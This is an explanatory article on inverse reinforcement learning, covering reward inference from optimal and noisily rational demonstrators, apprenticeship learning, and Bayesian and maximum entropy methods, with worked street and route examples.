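# Inverse reinforcement learning with a semi-rational human model

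## Recovering a reward from observed behaviour, 1998 to 2000

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a goal from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how good it is, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In IRL, the program starts with a record of someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000.

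A system built on this idea starts with an assumption about how the person it observes, the demonstrator, chooses actions. Given that assumption, it infers a reward function that accounts for the actions, then looks for the behaviour that earns the most of that reward. The approach is attractive because the system could in principle outperform the demonstrator. A chess player who blunders still wants to win, so a program with a good model of how people blunder could infer that goal from the player's moves and pursue it without repeating the blunders. Much of the research since has been about whether this works in practice.

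### A street with three places

In a simple example, a street has a station at its west end, a square in the middle and a library at its east end. Each minute, a woman there steps east or west. If she tries to step west from the station or east from the library, she stays where she is.

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (the three places), actions (east and west), transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each state after each action. Here every step succeeds, but on an icy day a step east might fail one time in ten. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, since a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ.

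Suppose the woman gets a reward of 1 for each minute in the library and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Staying in the library for good is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. Starting one step away, in the square, is worth 9, and starting at the station is worth 8.1.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and her policy is to go east everywhere. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward of taking it now and then following a given policy. In the square, east has a Q-value of 9 and west has 7.29, because a step west delays her by two minutes. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q-value, and the regret of any other policy is how much less reward it yields than the optimal one.

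The planner is the process, good or bad, that turns a person's reward function into a policy. An observer on the street sees the woman's steps but not her reward function or her planner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes IRL as inverting a model of the planner. The observer starts with a guess about the planner, called the demonstrator model, and uses it to work back from the steps to the reward.

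### Why pose the problem backwards

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, set out the problem in three pages at a conference on learning theory. Part of his motivation was scientific, because the reward function of a person or an animal cannot be observed directly. A foraging animal may trade food against distance and danger, and a biologist who wants to know how much weight it gives each has to estimate this from what the animal does.

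The other part was the engineering problem of choosing a reward. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) borrow the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, and note that reinforcement learning does not specify what reward to give it. The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* makes the same point with driving. A designer would find it easier to record good drivers than to list everything they attend to and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign.

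Others had asked versions of the question before. Rawat and Rust trace one line of this work to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 worked on recovering the objective behind a linear control rule, and another to economists who from the 1980s estimated people's preferences from sequences of choices. The economists mostly wanted to predict how people would respond to changes such as a new tax. Russell's version added the third step, in which a machine adopts the inferred goal and acts on it.

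### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used the simplest available model of the demonstrator, which assumes that it acts optimally, and asked which reward functions are consistent with that assumption. They characterised all such functions for an MDP with finitely many states, when the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the demonstrator's action in every state.

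Write R for the list of rewards, one per state. Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's action, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and Pₐ for the same table under some other action a. The demonstrator's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix and the inequality has to hold in every row.

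The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R equals R + γP₁R + γ²P₁²R and so on, which is the value of each state, meaning the discounted reward that the demonstrator's policy collects from it. Multiplying by P₁ gives the average value of the next state under the demonstrator's action, and multiplying by Pₐ gives the same for the alternative action. The condition is therefore that no single departure from the demonstrator's policy leads, on average, to a more valuable state.

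*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, gives the short proof. A policy is optimal exactly when its action has the highest Q-value in every state. Each Q-value is the reward of the current state plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The current reward is the same for every action, so it cancels when Q-values are compared, leaving only the comparison of the next states' expected values.

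On the street, the condition has one row per place. Working through the arithmetic for a woman who always goes east leaves two requirements:

- The library's reward is at least as high as the square's.
- The station's reward is at most 0.1 times the square's plus 0.9 times the library's.

Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the station, square and library are consistent with the observed behaviour. So are rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, which would describe someone who also rather likes the square, and −1, −1 and 0, which would describe someone who gets nothing from the library but dislikes being outdoors.

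### Too many explanations

Rewards of 0, 0 and 0 also pass, because they make all policies equally good, and hers is therefore optimal. The same is true of any behaviour in any MDP, so the all-zero reward always solves the problem as Ng and Russell first stated it. This solution is useless, because a machine that adopted it would have no reason to choose one action over another.

They responded with a rule for choosing among the reward functions that make the observed behaviour optimal. The rule maximises the margin by which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action, summed over the states. Because multiplying all the rewards by ten would increase this margin without changing which actions are best, the rule caps the size of each reward. It also subtracts a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute sizes, which favours reward functions that are nonzero in only a few states.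 The objective and constraints can all be written in linear form, so a standard linear program finds the answer efficiently.

In the street example, the rewards the program returns depend on the penalty weight λ. With each reward capped at 1 in size and the margin measured by the left-hand side of the condition, the total margin is 3.8 times the library's reward, minus 1.8 times the square's, minus 2 times the station's. When λ is below 1.8, the program returns −1 for the station and the square and 1 for the library. Between 1.8 and 2, the square's reward drops to zero. Between 2 and 3.8, the station's does too, leaving only the library's reward of 1. Above 3.8, all the rewards are zero again. The woman's behaviour is identical in each case. A light penalty yields a dislike of stations that nothing in her walk supports, and the library-only answer reflects the observer's preference for simple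 explanations. Ng and Russell did call their criteria heuristics.

For most real demonstrators, the observer has only recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Ng and Russell's third algorithm handles this case. It describes each state by a few features (for a car, perhaps its average speed) and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those features. Starting with one random candidate policy, it chooses the weights under which the demonstrator's trajectories most outperform the candidates, computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds that policy to the candidates and repeats.

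No rule of choice removes the underlying ambiguity, which goes well beyond the all-zero case. Decisions stay the same if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, or if the reward is changed by potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. Shaping takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Φ as a credit: every policy that starts in state s loses the same total, Φ(s), so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

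Let Φ be 10 in the library and 0 elsewhere. The woman's reward of 1 per minute in the library becomes 9 for stepping from the square into the library, 0 for staying there and −9 for stepping out. The original reward describes someone who enjoys being in the library, while the new one describes someone who enjoys arriving. She would walk east under either reward, so no number of observations on this street could tell them apart.

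Skalse and colleagues later worked out exactly how much room there is when rewards may depend on actions and next states. Their theorem amounts to a recipe. Assign any value at all to each state. Set the expected reward of each optimal action so that it equals the value of the current state minus γ times the expected value of the next. Give every other action anything lower. The result explains the behaviour perfectly. (They assume a demonstrator who sometimes takes every action that is optimal, which does exclude the all-zero reward for someone who only ever goes east.)

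The discount factor γ is another unknown. A woman who leaves a station worth 0.8 for a library worth 1 is behaving optimally if γ = 0.9, but not if γ = 0.5, because the delay then reduces the library's value below 0.8. Ng and Russell took γ as known, and many later algorithms do the same, as *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

### Copying the walk or inferring its purpose

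Imitation, also called behavioural cloning, copies the demonstrator's policy without inferring a reward. It learns which action the demonstrator takes in each state and repeats it. If the machine will act in the same environment as the demonstrator, it is hard to justify the extra work of inferring a reward just to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

The case for IRL is that a reward function remains useful when the environment changes. The Gradient quotes Ng and Russell calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits Russell with making this point about small changes to the environment, and *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) lists sensitivity to such changes among the weaknesses of behavioural cloning.

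Suppose a barrier now blocks the way from the square to the library, and a new path leads from the station's west side round to the library. A machine that copied "go east" would walk to the square and push against the barrier indefinitely, while one that inferred rewards of 0, 0 and 1 would compute a new policy and go west.

Rawat and Rust report a simulated experiment of the same kind, which Fu and colleagues published in 2018. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk from demonstrations, and the experimenters then disabled two of its legs. The version trained by an imitation method failed completely, while the version trained on a reward that Fu and colleagues had designed to be portable developed a new crawling gait.

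That result needs care, because ambiguity that was harmless on the old street can matter on the new one. Rewards of 0, 0.95 and 1 also explain the original walk. With the barrier in place, though, they make it optimal to stay in the square (worth 9.5) instead of taking the long way round (worth 9.05). The arrival reward can fail more badly. If the machine has stored it as "9 for going east from the square", pushing on the barrier earns 9 a minute and becomes the best action. Storing the shaping term as a rule about where each move actually ends avoids this. Rawat and Rust note that Ng and colleagues originally defined shaping in that form. The other form averages the term over the transition probabilities, which here are those of the old street.

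Skalse and colleagues proved a more general negative result. If rewards may depend on the next state, the old data place essentially no limit on the inferred reward wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones. For example, nobody saw the woman step east from the square and stay put, so her behaviour is no evidence about what that is worth to her. Restricting what the reward can depend on helps. Fu and colleagues' guarantee requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state.

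More varied observations also help. Seeing the woman turn back at the barrier would rule out both faulty explanations above. Amin, Jiang and Singh built on this idea in 2017 with a machine that acts for a person across a sequence of tasks and receives a new demonstration whenever its choice is worse than what the person would have done. A reward can therefore transfer where a policy cannot, but only with assumptions or data beyond a single set of demonstrations.

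### The optimal demonstrator

Ng and Russell's version assumes that the demonstrator's policy is optimal for her reward function. No policy can then earn more reward in the task the observer watched, so her regret is zero and a machine can at best match her. Any improvement has to come from something outside that task, such as a changed street or a machine that walks faster.

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and the assumption then does harm because the algorithm has to find a reward for which the mistake was the right choice. Suppose the woman wants to reach the library but always turns back at the square because she falsely believes the library has closed. She sets out east from the station, and if she happens to be in the library, she stays. Under the condition, her choice at the station implies that the square is at least as valuable as the station, her choice at the square implies that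 the station is at least as valuable as the library, and her choice at the library implies that the library is at least as valuable as the square. All three must therefore be equal. The only rewards that fit are the same everywhere, so her one mistaken belief leads the observer to conclude that she does not care where she is.

Ng and Russell listed suboptimal demonstrators among the important directions for further work, as The Gradient notes. Later work usually assumed that the demonstrator errs at random and makes serious errors less often. Whether errors can be identified from behaviour alone is a harder question, which researchers did not address directly until the second half of the 2010s.

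## Acting on the inferred reward, from 2004

Ng and Russell's algorithms find a reward function but do not turn it into behaviour. Computing the optimal policy for the inferred reward is risky, because many reward functions fit the same record and some of them lead to very different behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that produces a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator under every reward function of a certain form, so there is no need to identify the correct one.

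### Feature expectations

Like Ng and Russell's third algorithm, Abbeel and Ng's treats the reward as a weighted sum of features. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1. In highway driving, their main example, one feature is 1 if the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 if it is not. For a state s with k features φ₁(s), …, φₖ(s), the reward is

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

or w · φ(s) for short. The designer chooses the features, and the weights w are unknown. To fix the scale, the absolute sizes of the weights add up to at most 1.

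Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the value of a policy. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. The machine estimates μ for the demonstrator by averaging the discounted totals over the recorded trajectories.

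In the example of the woman on the street, again with γ = 0.9, suppose each place has one feature, which equals 1 when she is there. If she walks straight from the station to the library and stays, her feature expectations are 1 for the station, 0.9 for the square and 8.1 for the library.

Suppose today she is heading for the library but absent-mindedly turns back once at the square before going on. She is at the station in minutes 0 and 2, in the square in minutes 1 and 3, and in the library from minute 4. Her feature expectations are now 1.81, 1.63 and 6.56. If she cares only about the library, the detour lowers her reward by 8.1 − 6.56 = 1.54.

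### The loop

The algorithm works much like Ng and Russell's third one, alternating between finding weights that favour the demonstrator over a growing collection of policies and adding the optimal policy for those weights to the collection. Abbeel and Ng choose the weight vector of length at most 1 that gives the demonstrator the widest margin over every policy in the collection. The loop stops once that margin is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε.

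Finding the weights takes the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classification method, uses to separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only the demonstrator's point. Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version based on geometric projection, which converged slightly faster in their tests.

In the street example, suppose the first policy is to stay at the station, with feature expectations of 10, 0 and 0. The weights that best separate the woman's behavior from this policy are −0.77 for the station, 0.15 for the square and 0.62 for the library. The optimal policy for those weights is to walk straight to the library, so the algorithm adds that policy.

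The algorithm next looks for weights under which her walk earns more reward than both policies. She spends more time in the square than either policy does, and the best weights are −0.34, 0.81 and −0.47. Under this reward, the best policy is to pace between the station and the square forever, which has feature expectations of 5.26, 4.74 and 0. Once that policy is added, no weights make her walk earn more than all three, and the algorithm stops.

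The machine can then mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start, with suitable probabilities, and following it throughout. The mixture that matches the woman's feature expectations walks straight to the library with probability 0.81 and paces forever with probability 0.19. The mixture looks nothing like her walk, but it earns the same reward on average for any weights on the three places.

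A machine that optimised only the last reward the loop found, with its high weight on the square, would never reach the library. Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the demonstrator's reward function, and that their guarantee does not depend on recovering it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between acting well and knowing the goal. They studied a demonstrator who is still learning which action is best, and whose average regret per step shrinks to zero. A machine that always picks the demonstrator's latest action has a total regret at most 1 above the bound on the demonstrator's total regret. But no algorithm can guarantee that its estimates of the rewards become accurate.

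### Why matching only equals the demonstrator

The proof of Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is short. Let π be a policy whose feature expectations are within distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. For any weights w that the demonstrator might have,

|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The equality holds because values are weighted sums of feature expectations. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The last step holds because w has length at most 1.

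Abbeel and Ng also proved that the loop stops after a limited number of rounds, and that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ) recorded trajectories are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. This number depends on the number of features but not the number of states. The bound is very conservative. For three features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.5 and 95% confidence, it gives about 11,500 trajectories, but a single two-minute drive was enough in their driving tests. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the loss grows in proportion to the largest error in that approximation. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2008 method for noisy demonstrators, has the same performance guarantee.

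Because the proof bounds the absolute value of the difference, a policy that matches the demonstrator can be at most ε worse or better. The woman's detour lowered her reward by 1.54, and it lowers the machine's by the same amount.

Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could do better with the same algorithm by examining the policies in the collection and picking a good one. For any weights, at least one of these policies does as well as the demonstrator, to within ε, and it may do much better. On the street, the collection includes the straight walk to the library. But the designer would have to recognise the straight walk as the right choice, because the algorithm gives no reason to prefer it to endless pacing.

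Their experiments were consistent with this. In a 128-by-128 grid with hidden rewards, the algorithm needed only a few trajectories to approach the demonstrator's performance, far fewer than methods that copied actions directly. The demonstrator was optimal, so no policy could have surpassed it. In the driving simulator, one of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and they chose the final policies by inspection. When the style was to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was in collision 12% of the time and the learned policy 13%. When it was to stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars, the algorithm assigned a small positive weight to collisions, although the driver was indifferent to them.

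Barnes and colleagues (2024) estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, used those preferences to recommend routes, and reported a 16–24% improvement in route quality. Rawat and Rust describe this as the largest published application of inferred rewards that they know of.

### A game with known signs

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes Abbeel and Ng's method as a game between two players. One looks for a linear test that distinguishes the machine from the demonstrator, and the other tries to pass every such test. Syed and Schapire's 2007 paper, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, changed the game in one important way that removed the limit on performance.

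They assume the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad, but not how much each feature matters. The designer codes every feature so that more is better. In their driving simulator, for example, the collision feature is 0 when the car touches another and ½ otherwise. The weights are then all zero or positive, and they add up to 1.

One player chooses a mixed policy ψ. The other chooses the weights, with the aim of making ψ look as bad as possible compared with the demonstrator. The value of the game is

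v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E].

This value is the largest lead over the demonstrator that a policy can guarantee without knowing the weights. It is never negative, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem the value would be the same if the weights were chosen first, and an optimal policy for any fixed weights does at least as well as the demonstrator. The value is positive whenever some mixture of policies beats the demonstrator on every feature.

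Suppose a bicycle courier's rides have two features, speed and safety, and more of each is better. Her feature expectations are 5 for speed and 3 for safety. She could have taken the main road, which is faster, or the back streets, which are safer.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Lead over the courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The courier's own riding | 5 | 3 | – |
| Main road | 9 | 3 | +4 and 0 |
| Back streets | 3 | 9 | −2 and +6 |
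| Main road ⅔ of the time, back streets ⅓ | 7 | 5 | +2 and +2 |

If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the courier earns 3 + 2w and the mixture in the last row earns 5 + 2w, so the mixture is better by 2 for any w. Neither route alone is always better than her own riding, because the back streets are worse if she cares only about speed and the main road is no better if she cares only about safety. A feature-matching algorithm would aim for exactly her own 5 for speed and 3 for safety.

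Syed and Schapire found such mixtures by adapting a game-solving method that adjusts weights over many rounds. All features start with equal weight. In each round, the algorithm computes the best policy for the current weights and compares it with the demonstrator on each feature. It then reduces the weights of the features on which the policy is furthest ahead. Choosing the main road lowers the weight on speed, which makes the back streets more attractive in the next round. Over many rounds, the algorithm picks the main road about twice as often as the back streets. The final policy mixes the policies from all the rounds equally. With enough rounds and demonstrations, its value is at least V(π_E) + v* − ε with high probability.

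The improvement depends entirely on knowing the signs. A designer who is unsure about a feature can include both the feature and its negative. If the courier's designer did this for speed and safety, the mixture's lead of 2 on safety would also be a deficit of 2 on "negative safety". The mixture could avoid a deficit only by matching the demonstrator exactly. Syed and Schapire point out that v* is then zero and their algorithm will mimic the demonstrator, just as Abbeel and Ng's does.

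Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with feature matching in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. Feature matching reproduced that rate, while their algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Feature matching reproduced this behavior, while their algorithm drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

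That second result is weak evidence about learning from the demonstrator, because the algorithm drove the same way without any demonstrations. The new policy was also better only by the designer's standard. The bad driver was trying to hit cars, so the policy was worse by that driver's own goal. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm treated a similar driver's collisions as part of the goal, while Syed and Schapire's treated them as mistakes because the designer had decided in advance that collisions were bad.

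Abdel Sadek and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a policy "might even outperform the human's". The "might" is needed because v* cannot be positive if the demonstrator is already optimal, or if no mixture beats the demonstrator on every feature. Later researchers looked for the extra information elsewhere, for example in demonstrations ranked from worse to better.

### Helicopter flights as noisy copies

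A learner can also improve on the demonstrations when the demonstrator repeats a task and makes different mistakes each time. A group at Stanford University used this idea to fly a remote-controlled helicopter. In an earlier system, described in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) had flown flips, rolls and two kinds of funnel along target paths that they specified by hand. This approach failed on harder manoeuvres because it is difficult to write down a path that the helicopter can physically follow.

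Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, inferred the target path from an expert pilot's flights instead. They assumed that the pilot intended a single trajectory and that each flight was a noisy copy of it. Averaging the flights would not work because the pilot flew each one at a slightly different pace, so the same second of two flights might belong to different parts of the manoeuvre. An average path might also not obey the helicopter's physics.

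Their model represents each recorded moment j of a flight as

yⱼ = z_τ(j) + δⱼ + noise.

Here z is the intended trajectory, including the helicopter's motion and the control inputs. τ(j) is the point in that trajectory that the pilot had reached by moment j, and δⱼ is a slow, unintended drift in position. The intended trajectory also has to follow an approximate model of the helicopter's dynamics, corrected where the flights consistently departed from its predictions.

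The trajectory, the timing and the amount of noise are all unknown, so the algorithm alternates between estimating them. With the timing fixed, it estimates the trajectory and the noise using a Kalman smoother, a standard tool for recovering a path from noisy measurements. With the trajectory fixed, it finds the best alignment of each flight to that trajectory using dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition. The aligned flights also provide data for a more accurate model of the dynamics at each stage of the manoeuvre. During flight, a controller recalculates its plan 20 times a second, looking two seconds ahead and penalising deviations from the target trajectory.

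With this approach, the helicopter's position during in-place rolls varied with a standard deviation of about 2.3 metres, compared with about 4.6 metres for the earlier system. The group had repeatedly tried and failed to hand-code a path for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings rapidly back and forth with its tail towards the ground. With the learned trajectory, the helicopter flew it on the first attempt. It also flew a complete airshow with an average (root mean square) position error of 3.29 metres, which fell to 1.75 metres after the group added data from its own flights to the dynamics model.

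Coates and colleagues report that the helicopter outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in all cases. The figures above compare the system with its predecessor and its own target, so they do not measure this directly. The evidence comparing it with the pilot consists of plots of the flight paths and the pilot's own opinion. A later paper, *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010), reports that he agreed the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

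Some of the advantage probably came from steadier control, which would help even if the machine had learned nothing about the pilot's intentions. But the inferred path was also better than the pilot's in at least one respect. Its loops were rounder and more consistent, although nobody had told the algorithm that loops should be round.

The engineers did supply much other information by hand. They told the algorithm that flips, rolls and tic-tocs should stay in one place, that loops and several other manoeuvres should lie in a vertical plane, and that the "hurricane", a fast backward funnel, should lie in a horizontal one. *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control* calls such prior knowledge a key component of the approach. The engineers also selected the demonstrations, typically collecting about ten flights of a manoeuvre and keeping the five or so that were reasonably good.

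This differs from reward inference proper because the algorithm infers a path, not the reasons for it. The path and a penalty for leaving it together form a kind of reward function, and the 2010 account describes the method under the heading of learning a reward function. But the engineers chose the penalty themselves and found that a wide range of choices worked.

A path also transfers less easily than a goal. Abbeel and colleagues got the helicopter to perform "chaos", a manoeuvre in which it flips repeatedly while spinning rapidly, using only demonstrations of ordinary flips. To do so, they redesigned the controller to ignore the spin, and they set the spin rate of 320 degrees per second themselves.

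The method can remove mistakes only if they differ between flights or if the engineers have ruled them out in advance. If the pilot had flattened every loop the same way, the algorithm would have treated the flattening as part of what he intended.

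## The noisily rational demonstrator, from 2006

Under Ng and Russell's condition, one wrong turn at the square was enough to make the woman seem indifferent to where she was. In 2006, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich published maximum margin planning, which has a similar problem. It looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrator's behaviour clearly better than every alternative, but *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that there often isn't one, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the model of the task leaves out something she responded to.

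Around the same time, researchers began to model demonstrators who make mistakes. They assumed that a demonstrator may take any action, but takes an action less often the worse it is for her.

### The Boltzmann rule

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in state s chooses action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better action. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, she comes closer to always taking the best one. With β = 1, she chooses an action that is worse by 1 about 2.7 times less often than the better one, and an action that is worse by 3 about 20 times less often.

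The rule builds on a 1959 proposal by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. The Boltzmann rule sets that weight to exp(β × Q). Its name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula relates the probability of a state to its energy. Economists call the rule the multinomial logit, and Rawat and Rust cite Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and Rust's 1987 work on sequences of choices.

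### Three routes to work

Suppose a man walks to work by one of three routes. The left one follows the river, the right one goes through a market, and the middle one passes a little of each. An observer considers two possible goals. Under goal A he likes the river, and under goal B he likes the market. With β = 1, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Route | Worth under A | Chosen under A | Worth under B | Chosen under B |
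|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 70.5% | 0 | 3.5% |
| Middle | 2 | 25.9% | 2 | 25.9% |
| Right | 0 | 3.5% | 3 | 70.5% |

The figures for goal A come from the weights e³ = 20.1, e² = 7.4 and e⁰ = 1, each divided by their total of 28.5.

Before watching, the observer thinks the two goals equally likely. The man then goes left on the first two mornings and takes the middle route on the third. The probability of this sequence is 0.705 × 0.705 × 0.259 = 0.129 under goal A and 0.035 × 0.035 × 0.259 = 0.0003 under goal B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of goal A is 0.129 / (0.129 + 0.0003), or about 0.998. The third walk doesn't affect this, because he is equally likely to take the middle route under either goal.

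An observer who assumed that the walker always chose the best route would be unable to explain the three walks with either goal. Goal A would rule out the middle route, and goal B would rule out both routes that he took.

If goal A is true, the man's walks are worth 3 × 0.7054 + 2 × 0.2595 on average, or about 2.64. A system that always goes left gets 3. The system has no more information about the routes than he does, and the gain of 0.36 comes entirely from avoiding his errors. If goal B is true, the system gets nothing, but the chance of that is about 1 in 400.

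In this example, a machine that copied his most frequent choice would also go left. An inferred goal is more useful when the best action is hard to work out or the environment changes. If each route were a maze of side streets, the man might know what he liked and still plan badly, while a system with a map could find the best way. If the city opened a new riverside path worth 4 under goal A, a system that had learned that he likes the river could take it.

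### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalised this calculation from two goals to all the reward functions for an MDP. They assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward and that her policy does not change over time. Each action is then separate evidence about the reward function R, and the probabilities multiply:

P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R).

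P(R) is the prior, the observer's belief about R before seeing any actions, and each P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R) comes from the Boltzmann rule. The rule uses the Q-values of the optimal policy for R, so the model describes someone who may make a mistake now but evaluates each action as if she would make none afterwards.

The denominator of the Boltzmann rule depends on R, and leaving it out changes the answer. Suppose the observer adds a goal C, under which every route is worth 3, so the man is indifferent between them. His three walks have a probability of 1/27 = 0.037 under C, compared with 0.129 under A. If the observer compares only the numerators, C gets e⁹ and A gets e⁸, so C looks like the better explanation. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior (the updated probability) treats the denominators as one constant, and so does their proof about how fast their algorithm converges.

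The posterior covers many reward functions, but a system has to choose one policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it should average the reward functions, weighted by probability, and compute the optimal policy for the average. A fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its expectation over the posterior depends only on the mean rewards. In the route example, before the system sees any walks, the average rewards are 1.5 for left, 2 for middle and 1.5 for right, so it would take the middle route. After one walk to the left, the probability of goal A is 0.95, the average for left rises to 2.86, and the system switches to the left route.

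In a larger problem, the average has no simple formula. The algorithm takes a random walk through possible reward functions and spends more time on the probable ones. Computing the optimal policy for each reward function is slow, so the algorithm keeps the current policy and recomputes it only when a step of the walk makes some other action better.

The prior can include what the observer knows about the task. If most rewards are zero, the prior should have a sharp peak at zero. Ramachandran and Amir showed that with such a prior and an optimal demonstrator, the most probable reward function is the one that Ng and Russell's linear program returns. The program's penalty λ, which had seemed an arbitrary preference for simple explanations, is therefore equivalent to a prior belief.

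Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two simulated demonstrators. One had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned slightly too few steps ahead. For both, the method inferred rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and the resulting policies lost less reward. Neither demonstrator followed the Boltzmann rule, so the method tolerated a somewhat wrong demonstrator model, although the demonstrators' errors were small by design. Ramachandran and Amir did not report whether the learned policies beat the demonstrators.

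### Maximum entropy IRL

Brian Ziebart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reached a similar model from a different starting point. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, but many mixtures of policies do that, including some that behave nothing like her. Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that match her feature expectations. Entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) for paths ζ, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Any other choice would favour some paths without support from the data.

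The form of the answer follows from calculus. Let f(ζ) be the list of feature totals along path ζ. To maximise entropy while matching the demonstrator's averages, introduce a multiplier θᵢ for each feature and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero. This gives log P(ζ) = θ · f(ζ) + constant, or

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the multipliers θ are read as reward weights, θ · f(ζ) is the total reward of the path. The result is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole paths, with β absorbed into the weights.

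To find the weights, the algorithm compares the demonstrator's average features with those the model predicts. It raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of than predicted, lowers the others, and repeats. When the outcome of every action is certain, this process can't get stuck on weights that are only locally best. The algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up the weights of all paths onward from each place, because a large network has too many paths to list. These totals give the probability of each turn, and a forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each place.

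In the route example, suppose the only feature is the amount of river on each route, with values of 3, 2 and 0. The man's three walks average 2.67. The model's expected value matches that average when θ = 1.08, which gives the routes probabilities of 72%, 25% and 3%. The right-hand route has the 3% probability, even though he has never taken it.

A machine that followed these probabilities would repeat his errors and also average 2.67. Abbeel and Ng's proof implies this limit. To do better, the machine has to treat θ as a reward function and take the best path.

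### Actions or whole paths

For a single choice among three routes, Bayesian and maximum entropy IRL use the same rule. They give different probabilities when paths branch. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths between two places. At the first junction, the demonstrator can take a high road straight to the destination or a low road that later splits in two. If she chooses among actions by their best outcome, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model, she takes the high road half the time and each of the two low paths a quarter of the time. If she chooses among whole paths, as in maximum entropy IRL, she takes each a third of the time.

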